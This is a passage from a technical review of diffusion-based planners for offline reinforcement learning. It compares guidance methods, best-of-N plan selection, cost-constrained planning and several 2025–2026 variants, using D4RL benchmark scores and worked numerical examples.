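Maze2D is a better test of steering here than in Diffuser's original experiments because this planner fixes only the current state. It has to find the goal through the returns, which drop by 1 point for every time step.

The study concludes that the two kinds of guidance perform comparably, which is fair in the sense that neither did better everywhere, but the gaps are large. Reward-gradient guidance scored 34 points higher than return-conditioned guidance in Maze2D and 14 points higher in AntMaze, but 26 points lower in Kitchen. In AntMaze, return-conditioned guidance did worse than unguided sampling. Its weight could not go below 1, so tuning could not switch it off. The weight for reward-gradient guidance could fall almost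 to zero, which may be why that method never did much worse than unguided sampling.

Return conditioning's scores also varied erratically with stride. In the large maze, it scored 15.1, 29.6, 174.6 and 42.0 at strides of 1, 5, 15 and 25. If one picks the best stride for each maze, return conditioning averages 147.4 in Maze2D, while gradient guidance still averages 127.3. Which method scores higher therefore depends on how one chooses the stride. The reported errors cover variation between 500 test episodes but not between training runs, so some of the variation across strides may be due to chance differences between training runs.

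The rest of the planner can affect scores more than the choice of guidance. On AntMaze, the published averages are 13.3 for Diffuser and 3.0 for Decision Diffuser, while the same two kinds of guidance reach 71.3 and 57.1 in the newer planner.

The experimenters repeated the comparison on Adroit, the simulated hand. Selection averaged 69.5, return conditioning 67.7, gradient guidance 62.0 and no steering 60.9. Two-thirds of the gap between return conditioning and gradient guidance came from one of the four tasks, turning a pen to a required orientation. The experimenters also ran their own versions of the original planners, which scored 71.2 for Decision Diffuser and 58.9 for Diffuser. This gap is harder to interpret, because they tried 35 combinations of target and weight for Decision Diffuser on each task and describe no similar search for Diffuser.

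### Drawing several plans and keeping the best

Sampling with selection is a short algorithm:

```
1  observe the state s
2  draw N plans from the trajectory prior, each starting at s
3  predict the return of each finished plan with a value network
4  keep the plan with the highest prediction
5  infer the action that leads from s to the next state in that plan
```

The study used N = 50. Like Diffuser's guide, the value network learns by regression on recorded returns, but it trains only on clean trajectories. It never evaluates half-denoised plans, so it avoids the averaging error in Diffuser's guide. The planner also uses only the network's predictions, not their gradient, so errors in the gradient don't affect the plan.

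Selection also limits how often the planner can leave the data. Let A be any set of bad plans, such as those that pass through walls. The chosen plan can be in A only if at least one of the N samples is, so

P(chosen plan is in A) ≤ N · p(A)

If one in 1,000 plans from the prior crosses a wall, a planner that draws 50 plans will choose a wall-crossing plan at most 5% of the time, even if the value network scores such plans highest. Gradient guidance has no comparable limit, because a larger guidance weight can push every plan further from the data.

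### How common the good plans must be

*What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* attributes the results to data quality. Its histograms of recorded values show many near-optimal examples in Maze2D and AntMaze, but mostly suboptimal ones in Kitchen, the only family where return conditioning beat selection. The paper hypothesizes that selection beats guidance when a substantial share of the data is near-optimal.

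The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a fraction q of the prior's plans are good, the chance that 50 samples include at least one is 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. That is 92% for q = 0.05, 64% for q = 0.02 and only 5% for q = 0.001. Conditioning on a target return could help in the last case by making good plans more common among the samples.

The histograms are weaker evidence than they look, since the AntMaze one omits failed trajectories and so overstates how common good data are. Kitchen also allows a check that the study does not report. Only its "partial" dataset includes complete solutions, so selection should fall further behind on "mixed". But with each method at its best stride, return conditioning's lead is no larger on "mixed" (4.4 points, 78.6 against 74.2) than on "partial" (4.6 points, 98.6 against 94.0).

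The Adroit results give the hypothesis some support. The expert datasets come from a policy that solves the tasks. Half of each cloned dataset consists of 25 human demonstrations, repeated 100 times, and the other half comes from a policy that imitates them. Selection averaged higher than return conditioning on the expert data (115.4 against 111.7) and about the same on the cloned data (23.6 against 23.8). Each average depends heavily on one task, however. Selection scored 19 points higher on expert hammering and 11 points lower on cloned door-opening.

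Varying N tests the mechanism more directly, since finding rare plans takes more samples. In *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025) varied N in their own implementation of the study's planner. On Hopper medium-expert, which contains many expert runs, the score rose from 76.2 with one plan to 110.0 with five, then stayed level. On Hopper medium, it was 47.2 with one plan, 67.4 with five, 84.1 with 50 and 91.5 with 500. This pattern is expected if good plans are common in the first dataset and rare in the second. It supports the account of how selection works, although Ki and colleagues did not compare different values of N against either kind of guidance.

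### The cost of more plans

More samples do not always help. These are the averages from the same experiment, over five training runs:

| Plans drawn | Locomotion | Maze2D | AntMaze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 39.7 | 71.0 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 80.4 | 125.4 | 79.1 | 71.4 |
| 10 | 81.2 | 141.9 | 79.0 | 75.5 |
| 50 | 83.0 | 158.5 | 79.9 | 74.8 |
| 500 | 83.8 | 164.2 | 75.0 | 67.2 |

Ki and colleagues attribute the drops in score at N = 500 to out-of-distribution plans with inflated value estimates. The bound above shows how this can happen, since with 500 samples it allows a type of plan that makes up 0.1% of the prior to be chosen up to half the time. On one AntMaze dataset, the score fell from 86.4 with five plans to 62.2 with 500, slightly below the 66.6 with a single plan. Selection therefore also exploits errors in the value network, but a user can limit this by keeping N small.

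Out-of-distribution plans do not always lead to low scores. Ki and colleagues plot such plans in the large maze at N = 500, yet the score there was 201.8, no worse than the 197.6 at N = 50. Frequent replanning may have corrected the errors before they affected the score.

Selection also requires more computation. With 50 plans and 20 denoising steps, each decision takes 1,000 evaluations of the denoising network, compared with 40 for return conditioning with the same number of steps. Generating the 50 plans in parallel can limit the added delay, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

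Selection is also limited by the prior, since it can only find a good plan if the prior generates one among the N samples. Guidance can in principle reach plans that the prior would almost never produce, including some that do not work.

### What else made the planner strong

The study's recommended planner, Diffusion Veteran, combines selection with several other design choices. Removing only selection lowers its average score from 83.2 to 68.3 in AntMaze, from 83.8 to 52.0 in Kitchen, and from 163.6 to 37.2 in Maze2D. Selection therefore contributes most in Maze2D, where the agent in a typical recording wanders between random goals, and least in AntMaze.

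Stride matters most in AntMaze, where planning every step instead of every 25th lowers the average score from 83.2 to 57.8. Planning every step also lowers the score by 6 points in Kitchen, where the usual stride is 4, and by 21 in Maze2D, where it is 15. Longer strides let the same number of planned states reach further into the future, but scores do not rise steadily with stride, since a stride of 5 gives only 29.6 in AntMaze. Generating only states also helped.

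The denoising network is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of a plan directly, while Diffuser and Decision Diffuser use a convolutional network. With a convolutional network, the Maze2D average falls only to 155.2, but the best Kitchen average at any stride is 32.0. The Kitchen score probably exaggerates the transformer's advantage, because the original Diffuser scored 54.1 there with a convolutional network. The 32.0 seems to reflect a poor fit between the convolutional network and the rest of the new design.

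In locomotion, Diffusion Veteran averages 83.5, less than 2 points above Decision Diffuser. Its locomotion training also gave more weight to better recordings, so its prior was already somewhat steered toward them. A diffusion policy that generates single actions using a Q-network averages 87.9, and the study recommends such policies for tasks that need little planning.

The Kitchen score is the least reliable of these figures. Ki and colleagues' implementation averaged 79.9 in AntMaze and 158.5 in Maze2D, close to the original scores, but its 74.8 in Kitchen was 9 points below the original. Most of that difference came from the "partial" dataset, where the score fell from 94.0 to 76.2. Return conditioning leads selection in Kitchen by 4.8 points, about half the difference between these two implementations of the same planner. The 26-point gap between return conditioning and the gradient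 is much harder to explain by differences in implementation.

### Cases outside the benchmarks

Each of these D4RL tasks has one fixed reward, and the guide, the return labels and the value network are all based on it. The scores therefore do not reflect that Diffuser can accept a new guide without retraining, or that Decision Diffuser needs new labels when the reward changes. Selection resembles Diffuser in this respect, since a user can replace the value network and keep the prior. The main evidence on new goals still comes from the block-stacking and robot experiments, which do not compare all three methods. Recent work has not filled this gap, and *DPDP*, from November 2026, again reports results on D4RL locomotion, AntMaze and Maze2D.

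The benchmarks also contain little randomness, which hides a weakness that selection shares with Diffuser. Both rate a plan by the outcome it shows, even if that outcome is lucky. In the earlier example of the risky push and the safe push, 5% of the prior's plans show the risky push succeeding. A set of 50 samples has a 92% chance of including at least one such plan, which selection then chooses. The safe push always earns 2, but the planner would average about 0.6, and drawing more plans would lower that average.

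None of these comparisons deliberately tests what happens when a planner is guided toward something outside the data. The 6,000-model study came close, with target returns as high as 1.5, which is 50% above the best recorded return. But it reports only the results at the best setting for each task, so they do not show how performance changed as the target moved beyond the data, or as the gradient's weight varied by a factor of 10,000. Scores at every setting would show where each method begins to fail.

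## Planners that combine or replace the two methods

Planners published in 2025 and 2026 are designed to fix particular faults in the two methods. Some use both kinds of guidance, each for a different part of the goal. Others replace the target return, the starting noise or the step that turns a plan into an action. Two steer policies that choose single actions, so their results may not apply to whole trajectories.

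### A cost limit as a label, reward as a gradient

A delivery robot may have to move quickly while keeping its collisions below a limit. Offline safe reinforcement learning represents such constraints with a cost signal in addition to the reward. A trajectory's total cost C(τ) must stay within a limit l, which the user may change after training.

Neither kind of guidance alone handles a cost limit well. A return-conditioned planner could take the limit and a target return as two labels, but the best achievable return depends on the limit. If recordings with a cost of at most 10 reach returns of up to 50, and those with a cost of at most 30 reach up to 80, then asking for a return of 80 within a limit of 10 pairs labels that never occur together. A gradient planner could subtract a weighted cost from the reward, as the earlier planner TREBI does with the target p(τ)exp(β(R(τ) − nC(τ))), but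 the right penalty n changes with the limit.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*, divide the work. Their planner, TCDP, samples from

p(τ | C(τ) ≤ l) · exp(βR(τ))

Classifier-free guidance supplies the first factor, with the limit as the label, and the gradient of a return predictor supplies the second.

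Conditioning suits a cost limit because guidance should stop reducing cost once the plan is safe. Suppose the final cost of a half-denoised plan is normally distributed around a predicted value, with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is 10. Conditioning on the limit follows the gradient of log P(C ≤ 10), which lowers the predicted cost. The gradient's magnitude with respect to predicted cost is 1.19 when the prediction is 14, 0.40 when it is 10 and 0.03 when it is 6. The gradient of a fixed penalty is equally strong in all three cases. Reward has no such stopping point, and a planner can follow the reward gradient without knowing the best achievable return.

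Zhang and colleagues also rescale returns by their rank among recordings with similar costs, so one β works for every limit. They report that TCDP earned more reward than other methods within the limits on most tasks, but they give no scores.

### Keeping the reward gradient within the limit

*Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a planner with the same target distribution and division of work as TCDP. The paper reports scores but no comparison with TCDP, and it addresses a fault in the combination of the two methods.

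The reward gradient can undo the conditioning. For example, a noisy plan might become either a slow, permitted route with a return of 2 or a forbidden short cut with a return of 5. Under the limit, the exact reward gradient would average over permitted routes only. A guide trained on all the recordings averages over both kinds of route and pushes the plan towards the short cut.

Chen and colleagues therefore change the returns they train the guide on. The robot executes only the first few steps of each plan before replanning, so any cost in those steps is unavoidable. If a recorded trajectory has any cost there, they subtract a penalty large enough to rank it below every trajectory that has none. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 32-step plan, the penalty would have to exceed 27.5. This is cautious because the penalty applies to any cost in those steps, even though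 a limit of 10 permits some.

On DSRL, a benchmark of 38 simulated robot and driving tasks, the planner kept its average cost within a limit of 10 on 36 tasks, compared with 27 for the next-best method, FISOR, and 15 for TREBI. By the paper's count, it also earned the most reward of any method within the limit on 21 tasks. The same trained model adapted when the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 10 during an episode.

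These are averages over episodes, so a single episode may still exceed the limit. The planner can also be too cautious. On three driving tasks of medium difficulty, it earned a normalised reward of 0.17 or 0.18, while FISOR earned between 0.39 and 0.59 and also stayed within the limit.

To test the design, Chen and colleagues swapped the roles of the two methods, conditioning on reward and using a gradient to reduce cost. The reversed planner exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they tried, with costs 1.1 to 9.4 times the limit. This supports the original design, but the reversed planner may have failed because it needs a network that predicts cost from noisy plans, and they found that such predictions correlated weakly with the true cost. A better cost predictor might narrow the gap between the two designs.

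Their tests of the guidance weight ω also show imperfect conditioning. A finished plan either meets the limit or does not, so p(C ≤ l | τ) is 1 or 0, and raising it to a higher power changes nothing. The weight would therefore not matter if the guidance were exact. But with the strongest reward guidance they tried, raising ω from 2 to 3 cut the cost from 1.84 times the limit to 0.87 times. Raising ω to 9 cut the cost to 0.21 times the limit, but the reward fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The weight therefore compensates for errors, and the user has to tune it against the reward gradient.

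### Asking for better than average

Classifier-free guidance can also use a label other than return. A target return may be unachievable from the current state, and a high recorded return may be due to luck. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) instead condition on whether an action is better than average for its state. Their method, CFGRL, is for policies that generate single actions rather than trajectories.

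The label depends on the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much more an action is worth than the average action in the same state. The label is 1 if the advantage is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A policy conditioned on the label 1 has the form

π(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) · f(A(s, a))

where π̂ is the reference policy, here the recorded behaviour, and f is the optimality factor. For this label f is 1 when A ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

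Frans and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the reference policy's if f is bounded, nonnegative and nondecreasing in the advantage. Such a factor moves probability towards actions with higher Q, so the new policy's average Q in every state is at least V. The policy improvement theorem then extends this from single states to the whole task. The proof assumes exact advantages for the reference policy and exact sampling from the product.

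This label works in the earlier case, where the demonstrator rarely chose the good action and no target return worked. The average recorded return in that case is 0.18, and only the good action is better than average, so the policy always chooses it and earns 0.9 instead of 0.5. The label also stays achievable throughout an episode, because in any state some action is always at least as good as the average. Using this label requires a value function.

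### What a higher weight does to the improved policy

A guidance weight ω changes the target to π̂(a | s)f(A(s, a))^ω. Frans and colleagues state a second theorem, that the expected return never falls as ω rises. The claim holds for a single decision, but not in general for a sequence of decisions. The proof uses the advantages of the reference policy where it should use those of the policy at the lower weight.

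A small example shows the problem. At the start, the demonstrator takes two actions equally often. The first ends the episode with a return of 1. The second leads to another choice, where the demonstrator gets 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the second action appears to be worth only 0.5. With f = exp(A), the average return is 0.75 at ω = 0, 2.40 at ω = 1, 1.73 at ω = 3 and 1.03 at ω = 10. A high weight steers the policy away from the second action because the demonstrator usually chose badly after it, although the new policy would choose well. The first theorem still holds, since every positive weight gives an average return above 0.75.

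With the yes-or-no label, the ideal target does not depend on ω, for the same reason as with the cost limit, so any effect of the weight must come from the network's approximation or from the sampling. The results are mixed, which fits this account. Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions with more weight on the better ones, using the same value function for both. CFGRL did better on eight of nine tasks with exploratory data, using weights from 3 to 30. On nine tasks from a second benchmark, OGBench, each method did better on four and they tied on one. The largest gain there, from 3% to 57% success in a maze with teleporters, came at ω = 1, which involves no extrapolation.

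The value function in these tests also differs from the one in the theory. It is trained using IQL with a setting that puts V well above the average action's value, so the label marks actions that are much better than average.

The weight has a clearer role when the label is a goal state, because the factor f is then the probability of reaching the goal later. This probability varies between 0 and 1, so raising it to a power does change the target. This requires no value function. Across 24 goal-reaching tasks, a fixed weight of 3 beat ordinary goal-conditioned imitation on 17 and did worse on 3. In the largest point maze, success rose from 4% to 30%.

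Part of the argument carries over to trajectories. In a deterministic environment, one can treat a whole plan as a single action and label it by whether its return beats the average from its first state. By the first theorem's reasoning, conditioning on this label raises the average return of the plans. In a random environment, a plan includes chance outcomes, so the label would have to come from an estimate that averages over them, such as the advantage of the plan's first action. Frans and colleagues did not test a planner of this kind.

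### Rationing the guidance

Even with a well-chosen label, the designer must decide how strongly to guide sampling towards it. In *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies*, Sun and Cheng (2026) let the guidance weight vary during denoising. Their policy makes two predictions, one learned from all recorded actions and one from the 20% with the highest advantages. At each step, the sampler moves from the first prediction towards the second by a fraction between 0 and 1, so it never extrapolates beyond either.

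The fraction depends on a likelihood ratio. If the two predictions have means μ_all and μ_good and the same variance σ², a step that arrives at action a adds

(‖a − μ_all‖² − ‖a − μ_good‖²) / (2σ²)

to a running total. The total rises when the sample lands closer to the good prediction. The sampler follows the good prediction only as the total approaches a threshold, which Sun and Cheng set so that a chosen share of trial runs, such as 1%, exceed it.

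They describe this share as the rate of false activations, meaning runs that follow the good prediction without enough evidence. But the trial runs use the same sampler as the final policy, including guidance, so on similar states the share is just how often the total exceeds the threshold, whether or not the evidence is misleading. It limits how often guidance is used, which is useful but a weaker guarantee than a limit on false activations.

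Their measure of departure from the data is simpler. For each state, they compare the chosen action with the actions recorded in the 50 most similar states in the dataset. The action counts as a departure if its distance from those actions exceeds the 95th percentile of such distances in the dataset, so about 5% of recorded actions would also count as departures.

| Dataset | Actions outside the data, Q-gradient | Actions outside the data, likelihood ratio | Return, Q-gradient | Return, likelihood ratio |
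|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 6.3% | 1.8% | 363 | 329 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 13.1% | 1.1% | 598 | 558 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 3.8% | 0.4% | 373 | 315 |
| Hopper medium | 9.3% | 9.2% | 1,176 | 744 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 5.1% | 3.6% | 4,404 | 3,526 |
| Walker2d medium | 5.3% | 10.8% | 2,282 | 568 |

Likelihood-ratio guidance stayed closer to the data on five of the six datasets but had lower returns on all six. Adding a small Q-gradient step gave the highest return on every dataset but lost most of the improvement in closeness to the data. All the policies were weak. A return of 363 on Hopper is a D4RL score of about 12, while Diffuser scores 93.6 on the same dataset.

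The measure may be more useful than the method. A similar check on whole plans could use the nearest recorded trajectories, as LoMAP does, to measure how far each guidance weight moves the plans from the data.

### Learning where to start denoising

Prior Guidance, by Ki and colleagues, does not push the plan during denoising at all. It changes the noise from which denoising begins. (The "prior" in its name is the distribution of this starting noise, not the trajectory prior.)

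Prior Guidance uses a deterministic sampler, so a given starting array τᴺ always produces the same plan, and some starting arrays produce better plans than others. The method draws τᴺ from a learned normal distribution p_ψ(τᴺ | s), whose means and standard deviations depend on the current state s, instead of the usual standard normal distribution. The denoising network stays fixed.

Training needs a value network V for finished plans, like the one used in sampling with selection, and a second network V̄ that predicts a plan's value directly from its starting noise. It repeats four steps:

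```
1  take a recorded state s and draw τᴺ from p_ψ(τᴺ | s)
2  denoise τᴺ into a plan and score the plan with V
3  train V̄ to predict that score from τᴺ
4  shift p_ψ towards noise that V̄ rates highly, minus a penalty
```

The second network saves computation, because without it step 4 would have to pass gradients back through every denoising step. Ki and colleagues also tried passing gradients through every step and obtained nearly the same scores.

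The penalty keeps the learned distribution close to the standard normal one. If denoising maps each starting array to a different plan and can reach every plan, the divergence between the two distributions of starting noise equals the divergence between the resulting distributions of plans. The second is normally impossible to compute for a diffusion model, but the first has a formula. For the version that Ki and colleagues use, it is

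Σⱼ [log σⱼ + (1 + mⱼ²)/(2σⱼ²) − ½]

where mⱼ and σⱼ are the learned mean and standard deviation of entry j. Shifting one entry's mean by 1 costs 0.5. Narrowing its standard deviation to 0.1 costs 47, so the penalty strongly discourages the planner from always making the same plan.

Steering the initial noise avoids the two main faults of the alternatives. All the steering happens before the first denoising step, so the network never receives an array that a gradient has displaced partway through. The planner also draws one plan per decision instead of 50. Training follows the gradient of V̄, but wherever the distribution moves, the planner can check V̄ by denoising the noise and scoring the result. It cannot check V this way, so the method can still steer toward plans that V overrates, and only the penalty limits this.

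| Average D4RL score | Best of 50 plans | Prior Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| Maze2D | 158.5 | 164.6 |
| AntMaze | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| Kitchen | 74.8 | 81.3 |

Both columns come from the same implementation. About 90% of the locomotion gain comes from Hopper medium, where good plans are rare. Prior Guidance performs about as well as selection from 500 plans in locomotion and Maze2D, and it beats selection in AntMaze and Kitchen with any number of plans Ki and colleagues tried. The Kitchen result is the least certain, since the original implementation of selection scored 83.8 there. They also tried penalty strengths from 0.001 to 50 for Prior Guidance, while selection had no comparable setting to tune.

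The two divergences are only approximately equal, because real planners use too few denoising steps for the mapping to be exactly invertible. A single normal distribution may also be too simple when several routes are good. A mixture of normal distributions raised the AntMaze average to 85.8 but lowered the locomotion score to 82.4.

### Steering the action instead of the plan

All these methods steer the plan but execute it by imitation, because the inverse dynamics model favours the actions that the demonstrator used most. *DPDP*, from November 2026, instead uses a diffusion policy trained with a Q-network to determine which actions are favoured.

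Write g for the planned next state. By Bayes' rule, the inverse dynamics model is a product of two factors:

p(a | s, g) ∝ P(g | s, a) · π̂(a | s)

The first factor is the probability that the action leads to g, and the second is how often the demonstrator chose it. DPDP keeps the first factor but replaces the second, π̂, with the value-trained policy π_Q. Suppose one action reaches g with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4, and the demonstrator chose the first 90% of the time. Ordinary inverse dynamics picks the first action about 95% of the time. If π_Q assigns probability 0.8 to the second action, DPDP picks that action two-thirds of the time.

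One version makes the replacement during denoising, without further training. It adds the difference between the noise predictions of π_Q and π̂ to the inverse dynamics model's predicted noise. This resembles classifier-free guidance, with the two policies' predictions in place of the labelled and unlabelled ones. The sum is not the exact score at intermediate noise levels, so this version then runs extra random correction steps. Another version fine-tunes the inverse dynamics model to prefer actions drawn from π_Q over actions drawn from π̂.

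| Average D4RL score | Value-trained policy | Base planner | DPDP, during denoising | DPDP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 88.8 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.3 |
| Maze2D | 158.2 | 159.5 | 168.9 | 167.4 |
| AntMaze | 81.4 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 85.7 |

In Maze2D, both versions clearly beat the policy and the planner they are built from. The AntMaze gain is less certain because almost three-quarters of the fine-tuned version's improvement comes from one dataset. On that dataset it scored 92.8, while the other version scored 78.0, slightly below the base planner. Both versions are meant to produce the same distribution of actions, so a gap of about 15 points suggests that at least one of them does not. In locomotion, the policy does better without a planner.

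DPDP only chooses among actions that fit the planned next state, so it cannot correct a bad plan, and it has no effect when only one action fits.

### What a new reward would require

The designs store their goals in different places, which determines how much a user must retrain when the reward changes.

| Design | Where the goal resides | What to replace for a new reward |
|---|---|---|
| TCDP and decoupled guidance | Reward in a function, cost limit in an input | The guide |
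| CFGRL | An input, defined by a value function | The value function, the labels and the policy |
| Likelihood-ratio guidance | A second prediction, with a threshold that rations its use | The value function, the second prediction and the threshold |
| Prior Guidance | The distribution of the starting noise | Both value networks and the starting distribution |
| DPDP | A selection rule for the plan, a policy for the action | The value networks and the policy; also the fine-tuning, if used |

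TCDP and decoupled guidance keep most of Diffuser's flexibility. They can handle a new cost limit without retraining, but a new kind of cost requires retraining the denoising network. Prior Guidance can use the same denoising network for any reward, but adapting it to a new reward takes more training than selection does, since selection requires only a new value network.

Every design in the table except goal-conditioned CFGRL relies on a learned estimate of return or value. Ajay and colleagues hoped to avoid such estimates, but the newer methods use them and try to limit the damage from their errors. Other recent planners use the estimate in a search. *DPDP* cites some that search a tree of partly denoised plans and others that rank finished plans with a predictive model. These planners apply the goal when they select among plans, so they depend on how well the value estimate ranks plans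 that are not in the recordings.
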